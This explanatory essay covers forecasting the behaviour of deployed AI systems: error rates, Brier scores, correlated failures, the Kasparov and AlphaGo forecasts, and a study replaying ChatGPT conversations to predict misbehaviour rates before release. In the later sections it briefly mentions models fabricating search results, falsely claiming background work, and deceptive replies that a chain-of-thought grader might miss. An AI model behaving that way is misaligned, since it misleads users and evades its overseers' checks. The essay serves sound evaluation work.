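# Forecasting the overall behaviour of deployed AI systems and their individual outputs

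## What does it mean to forecast an AI system's behaviour?

Forecasting an AI system's behaviour means stating in advance what the system will do once people are using it. An aggregate forecast is about a rate, an average or a distribution over many uses, for example that a chatbot will answer 2% of next month's questions wrongly. A case forecast is about one particular input, for example that the chatbot will answer this customer's question wrongly. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London began to cover businesses against claims that arise from AI errors, according to *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS. An insurer offering such cover needs an aggregate forecast, because it cannot set a sensible premium without some idea of how often the errors happen. A customer who is about to book a flight based on one answer has more use for a case forecast.

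Forecasters of AI systems can also do things that are impossible with the weather or an election. They can copy the system, run it twice on the same input, change one part and watch what happens, or read the numbers inside it. How much this helps is an empirical question, and it depends first on what they are forecasting.

### From the exact words to the worst case in a year

A customer might ask an airline's customer-service chatbot, which runs on a language model, whether they can claim a bereavement discount after the trip. Someone could forecast any of the following.

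| What the forecast is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact text | The reply will consist of these 140 words in this order |
| The answer | The reply will state that the customer can claim after travelling |
| Success or failure on one request | The answer will contradict the airline's policy |
| The rate over a month | 2% of December's replies about fares will contradict the policy |
| The worst case in a year | No single reply next year will cost the airline more than $10,000 |

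A system's output is the exact text it produces. An outcome is a coarser fact about that output, such as the answer it gives or whether that answer is right. Thousands of different wordings can give the same answer, so a forecaster of outcomes can ignore most of the detail. A monthly rate, such as the share of answers that are right, pools many requests, so it usually varies less from month to month than outcomes vary from one request to the next.

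The worst case is again a single reply, but nobody knows beforehand which one, and the average is a poor guide to it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds) are benign, but a few are catastrophic.

Real disputes have concerned different rows of this table. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from Air Canada's chatbot that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him C$812.02, PYMNTS reports. A low error rate across the chatbot's other conversations would not have helped Moffatt. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, argues that organisations should look beyond the error rate to what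 they have made a chatbot available to say and do.

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths upgraded its shopping assistant, Olive, which then gave unclear or incorrect prices. The error rate matters a great deal in this case, because Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* notes that even minor pricing errors create legal exposure at scale.

### How a language model produces its reply

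A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this procedure for the company's Claude models. To avoid nonsense, the models draw only from the most probable tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

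Suppose that after "You can claim the discount" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "within", 0.3 to "before" and 0.1 to "only". If the customer sends the same question ten times, about six of the replies will probably continue with "within". Each word depends on the ones before it, so one word sampled early can change the whole answer. Differences between replies to the same input are called run-to-run variation.

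The exact text of a reply is a poor target for a forecast. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the chance of getting the reply made up of those tokens is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. The chance of getting the same answer, whatever the wording, may still be close to 1.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the system is supposed to choose the most probable token every time. In practice, some variation remains because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many other requests a server is handling. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. All the models showed low consistency, and agents often solved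 a task on some attempts but failed it on others.

### A deployed system is more than a model

The model itself is a large collection of numbers. The airline's customers deal with a larger system that also includes the airline's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools the model can use, such as a booking database, its settings, and the servers that run it all. Any of these other parts can change while the model stays the same.

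In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with that line, but one test in a later, broader set showed that it reduced performance by 3%. None of these changes affected customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, so a forecast of the model's behaviour that was accurate for them would have been wrong for users of Claude Code.

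Faults in the servers can have the same effect. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which degraded the responses. Anthropic reports that the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up questions tended to go there too, so an average over all users would have badly understated how much the error affected some of them.

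A forecast also depends on what users ask. The mix of requests a system receives, and how often each occurs, is its input distribution. If a storm closes an airport and half the passengers suddenly ask about refunds, the inputs no longer resemble those the forecaster relied on. This is called distribution shift, and it can make a forecast inaccurate even if nobody has changed the system.

### Forecasting success instead of full behaviour

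Passengers getting into a driverless car want to know whether it will arrive safely, and they don't need to know every turn of the steering wheel. Zhou, Casares and colleagues start from this point in their "Predictable AI" framework, which they published in January 2026 in *Predictable artificial intelligence*. They propose forecasting "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as success, safety, fairness or cost. The AI system solves the base problem of driving to the destination. A forecaster solves the "alt" problem of predicting whether the journey will go well, without having to work out what the car will do along the way. The forecaster can be a person, the system itself or an assessor, a second model that has learned from the system's past successes and failures.

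Their main illustration has six imaginary driving systems, A to F. Each has an average score of 62.5%, so an aggregate forecast cannot distinguish them, but they fail in different situations. Whether system A copes depends largely on how winding the road is, while B depends largely on the fog. For C and D, a forecaster needs to know both. E and F fail in patterns that no simple combination of bends and fog can capture, if there is a pattern at all. A passenger who looks at the map can therefore decide sensibly whether to take car A, but has only the 62.5% average to go on with car F.

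Zhou and colleagues define the unpredictability of a system, written ℚ, as the lowest average error that any forecaster in a chosen family can achieve:

ℚ = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the input, s the system and u the user. V is the indicator, such as safe arrival, and v is the value it takes. The forecaster p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, given the input, system and user. S is a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, and E is the average over the situations the system encounters. F is the family of forecasters under consideration, such as all simple formulas that use only one fact about the road.

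So how unpredictable a system is depends on the forecaster. System C is hard to predict for forecasters who know only about the bends and much easier for those who also know about the fog. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, and more information or a better method could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for the best forecaster, such as uncertainty about another driver's sudden swerve or the random draw of a token.

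The framework comes with a recommendation that developers put predictability ahead of performance. The paper acknowledges the objection that a system which always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, make a better case for the recommendation by comparing two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better on average but fails at random. They judge the first to be safer because a human can take over after dark. That is convincing as long as someone acts on the forecast and takes over, but otherwise the car with fewer failures is better.

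### How to score a forecast

For case forecasts the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of cases, f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But a perfect score may be impossible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the framework, uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster says 70% on every toss and still scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.

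The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which are worth measuring separately. Forecasts are well calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Researchers measure calibration by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average forecast with its actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

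Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a test of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

All of these scores also depend on correct judgments of what counts as a success. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Calibration looked better on the clean tasks. That makes sense, since an agent that is rightly confident in its solution will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

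Skill is how much a forecast improves on a naive one, such as the past rate. A simple measure is 1 − B/B₀, where B is the forecast's Brier score and B₀ is the naive forecast's. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a perfect forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a related measure, Winkler's score, on which 0 and 1 mean the same things. The comparison with a naive forecast is essential when failures are rare. If one request in 1,000 fails, a forecaster who gives every request a 0.1% chance of failure gets a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks very good even though the forecast uses no information about any particular request.

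Predictability is easy to miscalculate. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments at random, so it is right 20% of the time. They put its predictability, meaning how often the best forecaster would be right about success or failure, at 0.20. It should be 0.80, because someone who always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time.

Aggregate forecasts need a different measure of error, because a tenfold difference in failure rates matters even when it is small in absolute terms, such as 1 versus 10 failures per 100,000 requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the true rate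 is 20 or 5. A rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they add half a failure to every count and one to every total. To judge skill, they compare their forecasts with a naive forecast that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

A small example shows how these measures can give different results. Of 1,000 requests to the airline's chatbot, 100 failed. Ana gave every request a 10% chance of failure. Ben noticed that the failures came from 200 complicated requests, so he gave each of those a 50% chance and the rest 0%. Half of the 200 failed, and none of the others did. Carla singled out the same 200 but gave each only a 25% chance.

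| | Failures forecast | Multiplicative error | Brier score | AUROC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Carla | 50 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

The 100 failures each add 0.9² to Ana's total and the 900 successes each add 0.1², so her average score is (81 + 9)/1,000 = 0.09. She forecasts the overall rate perfectly and is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which requests are more likely to fail. Ben's score of 0.05 may be the best anyone could get if the outcome of each complicated request is really as unpredictable as a coin toss.

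Zhou and colleagues note that forecasts for single cases can be used to derive aggregate ones. This can be done by adding up the probabilities, but Carla's add up to half the true number of failures because she is too optimistic about every difficult request. Ana's forecast is therefore better for an airline that wants to budget for compensation, but Carla's are far more useful for deciding which replies a human should check before they go out.

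## Why might the overall pattern be easier to forecast than a single output?

Two arguments suggest that aggregate forecasts should be more accurate than case forecasts. According to the averaging argument, chance differences between individual cases largely cancel out over enough cases. This applies to coin tosses as well as chatbots. The goal argument applies only to systems that pursue a goal competently. A taxi passenger expects to reach the airport without knowing which streets the driver will take, and perhaps we can likewise foresee what a capable AI system will achieve without knowing how. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they make different assumptions and fail under different conditions.

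### How chance cancels out

Suppose a chatbot fails on each request with probability p, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The variance of a single outcome, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is then p(1 − p). The variance of the failure rate over n requests is much smaller:

Var(failure rate) = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the observed rate will be from p. Because of the square root, making the standard error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many requests.

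If a chatbot fails on 1 request in 10,000 and receives a million requests a month, a forecaster should expect about 100 failures a month. The number will be between 80 and 120 in about 19 months out of 20, but nobody can say which customers will get the bad answers.

A forecaster for a small airline with only 10,000 requests a month should expect one failure, give or take one, and more than a third of months will have none. The relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so averaging over many requests helps little if failures are very rare.

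Whether the overall pattern is easier to forecast also depends on how we score the forecasts. Predicting success for every request will be right 99.99% of the time, while predicting exactly 100 failures this month will be right only about 4% of the time. But always predicting success shows no skill at telling which requests will fail, and the airline doesn't need the exact number of failures. If it sets aside enough money for 120 failures, it will have enough in about 98 months out of 100.

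The formula assumes that the forecaster knows p. In practice, p has to be estimated, usually from a test, which has its own sampling error. If the developer tries 100,000 requests before release, it should expect 10 failures, give or take about 3, so its estimate of the rate will often be wrong by about a third. That error stays the same however many customers use the chatbot afterwards. With a test of m requests, the variance of the gap between the forecast and the observed rate is p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n). In this example, the forecast for the month will typically miss by about 33 failures, compared with 10 if p were known.

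### Which part of the uncertainty can a forecaster learn?

So far every request has had the same chance of failure, but real requests differ. Let q be the probability that the system fails on one particular request, which we could measure by sending that request many times. The overall failure rate p is the average of q over all requests. The variance of a single outcome then splits exactly into two parts:

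p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) reflects differences between inputs, which a forecaster can learn, at least in principle, by finding out what the difficult requests have in common. E[q(1 − q)] reflects run-to-run variation. Even someone who knows q for every request can't predict the system's random draws.

In the airline example from the previous section, where half of the 200 complicated requests failed and none of the other 800 did, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If each complicated request had a 50% chance of failing, 0.04 of this comes from differences between requests and 0.05 from run-to-run variation. The total equals Ana's Brier score, and the run-to-run part equals Ben's. Ben's skill of 0.44 is 0.04 divided by 0.09, the share of the variance that anyone could remove by looking at the requests.

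Someone forecasting a system's overall behaviour can often ignore whether its failures depend on the input or occur at random, but this difference determines how well someone can forecast individual outputs. Suppose two programs read invoices, a tenth of which are handwritten, and both succeed 90% of the time. The first fails on every handwritten invoice and never on a printed one, while the second fails on a random tenth of all the invoices it receives.

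| | Steady | Dicey |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to differences between invoices | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance due to run-to-run variation | 0 | 0.09 |
| Best possible Brier score for case forecasts | 0 | 0.09 |
| Failures in 10,000 invoices drawn from the usual mix | 1,000, give or take 30 | 1,000, give or take 30 |
| Failures in 10,000 if a fifth are handwritten | 2,000 | 1,000, give or take 30 |

Steady is useful because it has what Zhou and colleagues call a "validity envelope", the largest part of the input distribution on which the system's expected performance is above one chosen level and the forecaster's error is below another. Steady's envelope contains all printed invoices, so a company can give the handwritten ones to a clerk and have no errors. No envelope would get Dicey's error rate below 10%, so the clerk would have to check everything.

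But Steady's total is more sensitive to changes in the inputs. If a new client sends in a pile of handwritten invoices, Steady's failure rate doubles, whereas Dicey's doesn't change. Errors that depend on the input make individual failures easier to predict, but they can make a forecast of the total wrong if the forecaster hasn't noticed what they depend on.

"Learnable" here means learnable in principle. Zhou and colleagues note that a deterministic system has zero unpredictability if the forecaster can be any computable function, but that finding this perfect forecaster may be intractable. A system that failed on a fixed set of inputs with nothing recognisable in common would look just like Dicey to anyone without an enormous amount of data.

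### Failures that come together

The formula p(1 − p)/n also depends on the failures being independent. If the outcomes of any two requests have a correlation of r, the variance becomes

Var(failure rate) = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The extra term comes from the covariance between pairs of requests. The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of n individual variances, each p(1 − p), plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the formula for the variance of the failure rate. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of requests, so with enough requests even a tiny correlation accounts for most of the variance.

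At a failure rate of 1%, a forecaster would expect 10,000 failures in a million requests, give or take about 100 if the failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.001, if one request fails, the chance that another also fails rises only from 1% to 1.1%. But the term in square brackets is then about 1,001. Its square root is about 32, so the standard error is about 32 times as large, and the forecast becomes 10,000 failures, give or take about 3,150. The failure rate can be forecast only about as precisely as it could be for 1,000 independent requests.

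More requests would hardly reduce the standard error, because the variance approaches p(1 − p)r as n grows. In this example, the standard error never falls below 0.31 percentage points. If r were 1, all the requests would succeed or fail together, so forecasting the rate would be exactly as hard as forecasting one case.

Correlation adds the most uncertainty, relative to the expected count, when failures are rare. At 10 failures per 100,000, the same correlation widens a forecast of 100 failures from give or take 10 to give or take 316. Since the count can't fall below zero, this would mean many months with few or no failures and an occasional month with far more than 100.

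Correlations like this arise when many requests share a cause that the forecaster doesn't know about. A server fault or a new system prompt might raise the failure rate to 1.3% one month, and a fix might lower it to 0.7% the next. Within each month, the failures can look independent. So a developer who tests a chatbot a million times in one afternoon gets a precise estimate of that afternoon's failure rate but learns almost nothing about how much the rate varies over time. To learn that, the developer would have to collect data from different periods and conditions.

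AI systems are more exposed to shared causes than people are, because all copies of a model have the same blind spots, while call-centre workers each have their own. For an insurer that covers many businesses using the same model, the correlation r is as important as the probability p.

Steady's failures become correlated when something unknown changes the mix of inputs, such as a hospital that sends 5,000 handwritten invoices in one week. If invoices arrive independently and a tenth of them are always handwritten, the failures are independent, even though the inputs differ.

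### When a single case is easier to forecast

Although the overall pattern is usually easier to forecast, a single output is easier when the system is deterministic, the forecaster can see the input and knows how the system handles it, and the future mix of inputs is uncertain. Anyone who sees an invoice can tell whether Steady will read it correctly. But if the share of handwritten invoices next year could be anywhere between 5% and 30%, so could the failure rate. Someone who forecasts a 10% failure rate when the actual rate turns out to be 30% is off by a factor of 3, even though they would have forecast every individual invoice correctly.

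If an airline's chatbot gives practically the same answer every time someone asks about bereavement discounts, the airline needs to ask it only once to know what the next customer who asks will read. It is harder to forecast how many customers will ask next December, because that depends on things outside the system.

A single output is also often easier to forecast because the forecast is made closer to the event. When a person or program checks a request just before the chatbot answers it, the model and its instructions are already known. Someone who forecasts next year's failure rate has to allow for updates that the developer hasn't planned yet. Averaging over more requests reduces only the sampling error, which may be the smallest part of the uncertainty in a large system.

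### Foreseeing the result without the moves

The goal argument starts from an observation about chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he can find. But he can forecast that a game between them will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

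Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport even though he can't predict a single turn, and he doesn't need to know where they start. Most forecasting methods, by contrast, also predict the steps in between. To find where a planet will be in ten years, an astronomer runs a model forward step by step, which also gives the planet's position in every year before then.

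This forecast does require some knowledge of the friend, who must want him to catch the flight and must plan and know the city well enough to get him there. The forecast fails if any of these conditions isn't met.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes how we become less confident about a system's exact actions, but more confident about their final result, as the system becomes more capable. The term comes from the name of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

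Arbital also has a thought experiment that separates this argument from averaging. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a forecaster assigns a probability to every legal option. A second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. The forecaster makes the same predictions about both programs' next moves but should expect different results, because RandomBlue will probably lose to a decent player. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, its opponent should expect to do worse than before, since the program has probably found something strong, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

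A forecaster can work out an overall rate by averaging the probabilities for the individual cases. But the probabilities for Deep Blue's individual moves aren't enough to forecast the result of a game. The forecaster also needs to know that the program is trying to win and is good at it.

Some readers thought that an overall pattern can be easier to forecast than a single output even when no intelligence is involved. One of them, discussing the LessWrong repost *SEQ RERUN: Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, although many tosses will come out close to 50% heads. A comment under the original essay makes a similar point about a pinball, which follows an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that knowing the probability of each bounce is enough to predict where the pinball ends up, but knowing the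 probability of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, as the RandomBlue example shows.

A third commenter objects that feedback makes the result predictable, and that a system needs very little intelligence for that. This seems more important to me as a correction than as a refutation. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can forecast the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat measures the temperature and responds to any deviation, so the result stays the same while the actions vary. The driver does this too, by taking another street when one is closed.

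A coding agent that runs its tests and revises the program until they pass works the same way. A forecaster may be unable to predict the code but still be fairly sure that it will pass the tests. That confidence doesn't extend to whether the program does what the user wanted, because the agent's feedback comes from the tests.

### How much does unpredictability rule out?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

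The conclusion still allows a person to predict many of the system's decisions, just not all of them. It also assumes that the person works out the prediction in their head. Someone who runs a second copy of a deterministic chess program will know its next move without being any good at chess. Arbital also notes that the argument may not hold in very simple, closed domains, where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no system can outplay a careful human with a surprising move.

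Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld showing that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level of description, even though their details can't be computed without simulating every step.

A more serious difficulty for safety is that the steps matter as well as the outcome. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. For example, a driver can get to the airport by running every red light. Many of the forecasts developers need are about the steps, such as how often an agent will deceive a user or delete a file without permission.

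The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the argument to future AI. People can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Likewise, the smarter an AI is, the easier it should be to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it is steering toward. Programmers chose the chess program's destination, but a language model learns its tendencies in training, so a forecaster may not know what destination it is steering toward.

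### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Skill is the other thing a forecaster has to know, and chess players have a standard way of measuring it. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, their expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The formula contains no information about moves at all.

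In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at the board game Go. In March 2016 it was to play five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Everyone knew the program was built to win, so if knowing a system's goal makes its results easy to foresee, the result of this match should have been easy to forecast.

Many experts were wrong about who would win the match. CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game* reported in February that Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought the program had played a few levels below him in October and had not had enough time to improve. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected other opinions in January. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, would have bet on the human. Hajin Lee of the International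 Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, said only that "anything is possible". Fan Hui and the referee of his earlier match had both expected Fan to win.

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. Its moves were surprising as well, especially move 37 in the second game, which most professionals would not have considered.

The Elo formula would have made the forecast worse. A forecaster on the public website Good Judgment Open applied it to AlphaGo's published rating of 3,140 and Lee's 3,515 and got a 10% chance that AlphaGo would win. That is the chance of winning one game. If the games were independent, the chance of winning at least three out of five would be about 1%. The forecaster raised the 10% to 15% because the program was probably still improving, and then to 25% because the site's crowd forecast was 55%.

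The rating was out of date. DeepMind (2017) put the version that beat Fan at about 3,100 and the version that beat Lee at about 3,700. With the 3,700 rating, the formula gives AlphaGo about a 74% chance in each game and 89% in the match, assuming that the ratings are comparable. But nobody outside DeepMind had that rating before the match. Elo's method assumes that a player's strength changes slowly, which is reasonable for people, but AlphaGo gained about 600 points in five months.

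The final crowd forecast in Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) was 98% for AlphaGo. The forecast is less impressive than it looks because the question closed after the program had won the first two games.

So people could predict the result without predicting the moves once they had a recent track record, but they were much worse at it before then. Likewise, we are confident that Stockfish will win because it has beaten so many people. The goal argument therefore often relies on averaging over past results. It also works best where one number describes a player's skill reasonably well. Language models can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, so a forecaster can't assume that a rating on one applies to the other.

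### Predictable training and surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) made the contrast between a predictable whole and unpredictable parts a prominent theme in AI research. It described models such as GPT-3 and Gopher as having a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. Ganguli and colleagues thought that the predictable loss encouraged companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictability made it hard to anticipate what would happen when people used them.

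Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Researchers average this over a huge number of tokens. Scaling laws are formulas that forecast the final loss from the model's size and the amount of training data.

Averaging explains why researchers can measure one model's loss so precisely. The smooth curve along which loss falls as models get larger is a separate regularity that averaging doesn't explain. Researchers discovered it by training many models.

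A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 61% of the time. Accuracy per step has risen by only nine percentage points, but users would see a model that almost always failed the task suddenly complete it more often than not.

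Researchers have since tried to forecast more than the loss. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, cite methods from 2025 and 2026 that forecast performance on particular tasks, for example from a series of smaller models. They also test how well 11 language models and a range of statistical methods can forecast training itself, using 682 real training runs. Each forecaster is given the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts the rest.

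The skill scores compare each method with a simple forecast that the curve will stay at its last observed value. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and the best curve-fitting method, which used no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. These results support the earlier finding about loss, and they show that information about the experiment helps most when the curve alone predicts poorly.

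None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail, but information from related runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39%. In one set of experiments, a change in the code took effect only after the part of the curve shown to the forecasters. Given a description of the change, two of the language models correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Assuming that the leading run would stay ahead gave the right order in only 46% of pairs. A particular result can therefore be predictable if the forecaster knows its cause, even when the earlier part of the curve gives no sign of it.

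Zhao and colleagues also looked at AI agents that carry out research and improve their results over time. A forecaster that read several runs of each task together could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For a single run, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the result would stay at its last value. A laboratory could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to give more computing time, but they would be little help in deciding whether to stop a particular agent.

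## How well have developers forecast misbehaviour rates before release?

Averaging makes a failure rate predictable only if the developer already has a good estimate of it, and before release the developer has no record of the new model's real use to base one on. Safety tests are a poor substitute for that record. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the test messages about hate, but the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use was 0.039%.

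Their alternative, deployment simulation, has the new model write the next reply in conversations that people had with the previous model. They then compared the simulation's forecasts with what happened after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while people are still using GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
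2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
5. After the release, grade a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

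If the grader flags 25 in every 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, developers forecast that same rate after release. They don't need to understand why the model produces those replies. The method relies on averaging, so it gives no forecast for any particular user.

The same grader is used for both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so a grader that is too strict won't make the forecast look wrong. But the forecast therefore predicts how often the grader flags replies, which may differ from the true rate of misbehaviour. For some categories, the grader relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and could miss a deceptive reply if that reasoning didn't reveal the deception.

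The simulation also stops after one reply. In real use, people respond to what the model has written, so the conversation may develop in ways it never would have with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use through the API or the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what people do with these models.

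Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, meaning that the model does something its developer and users don't want. For example, it might invent the result of a search or say that it is working in the background when it isn't.

The researchers used conversations from GPT-5 for the first simulation, so their forecasts cover three later releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They ran the simulations for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had come out, which makes those forecasts retrospective. GPT-5.4 is the only release for which they finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

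### Will it get better or worse?

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI has difficult prompts for nine of the categories, which makes 27 cases over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of the changes that large.

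The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts is less secure than it looks. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe reply. The prompts therefore predicted no direction of change, which the researchers counted as wrong. That is a real weakness in a test, but in the other ten cases the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

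Because developers don't know before a release which rates will change a lot, they need to know how far to trust a simulation that forecasts a large change. Based on the rounded rates in the paper, the simulations forecast that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of those 12. The forecasts were less reliable about the size of the change. For example, unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 7.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 1.3 with GPT-5.2 in the simulations, but only from 5.5 to 5.0 in real use.

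### How close were the forecast rates?

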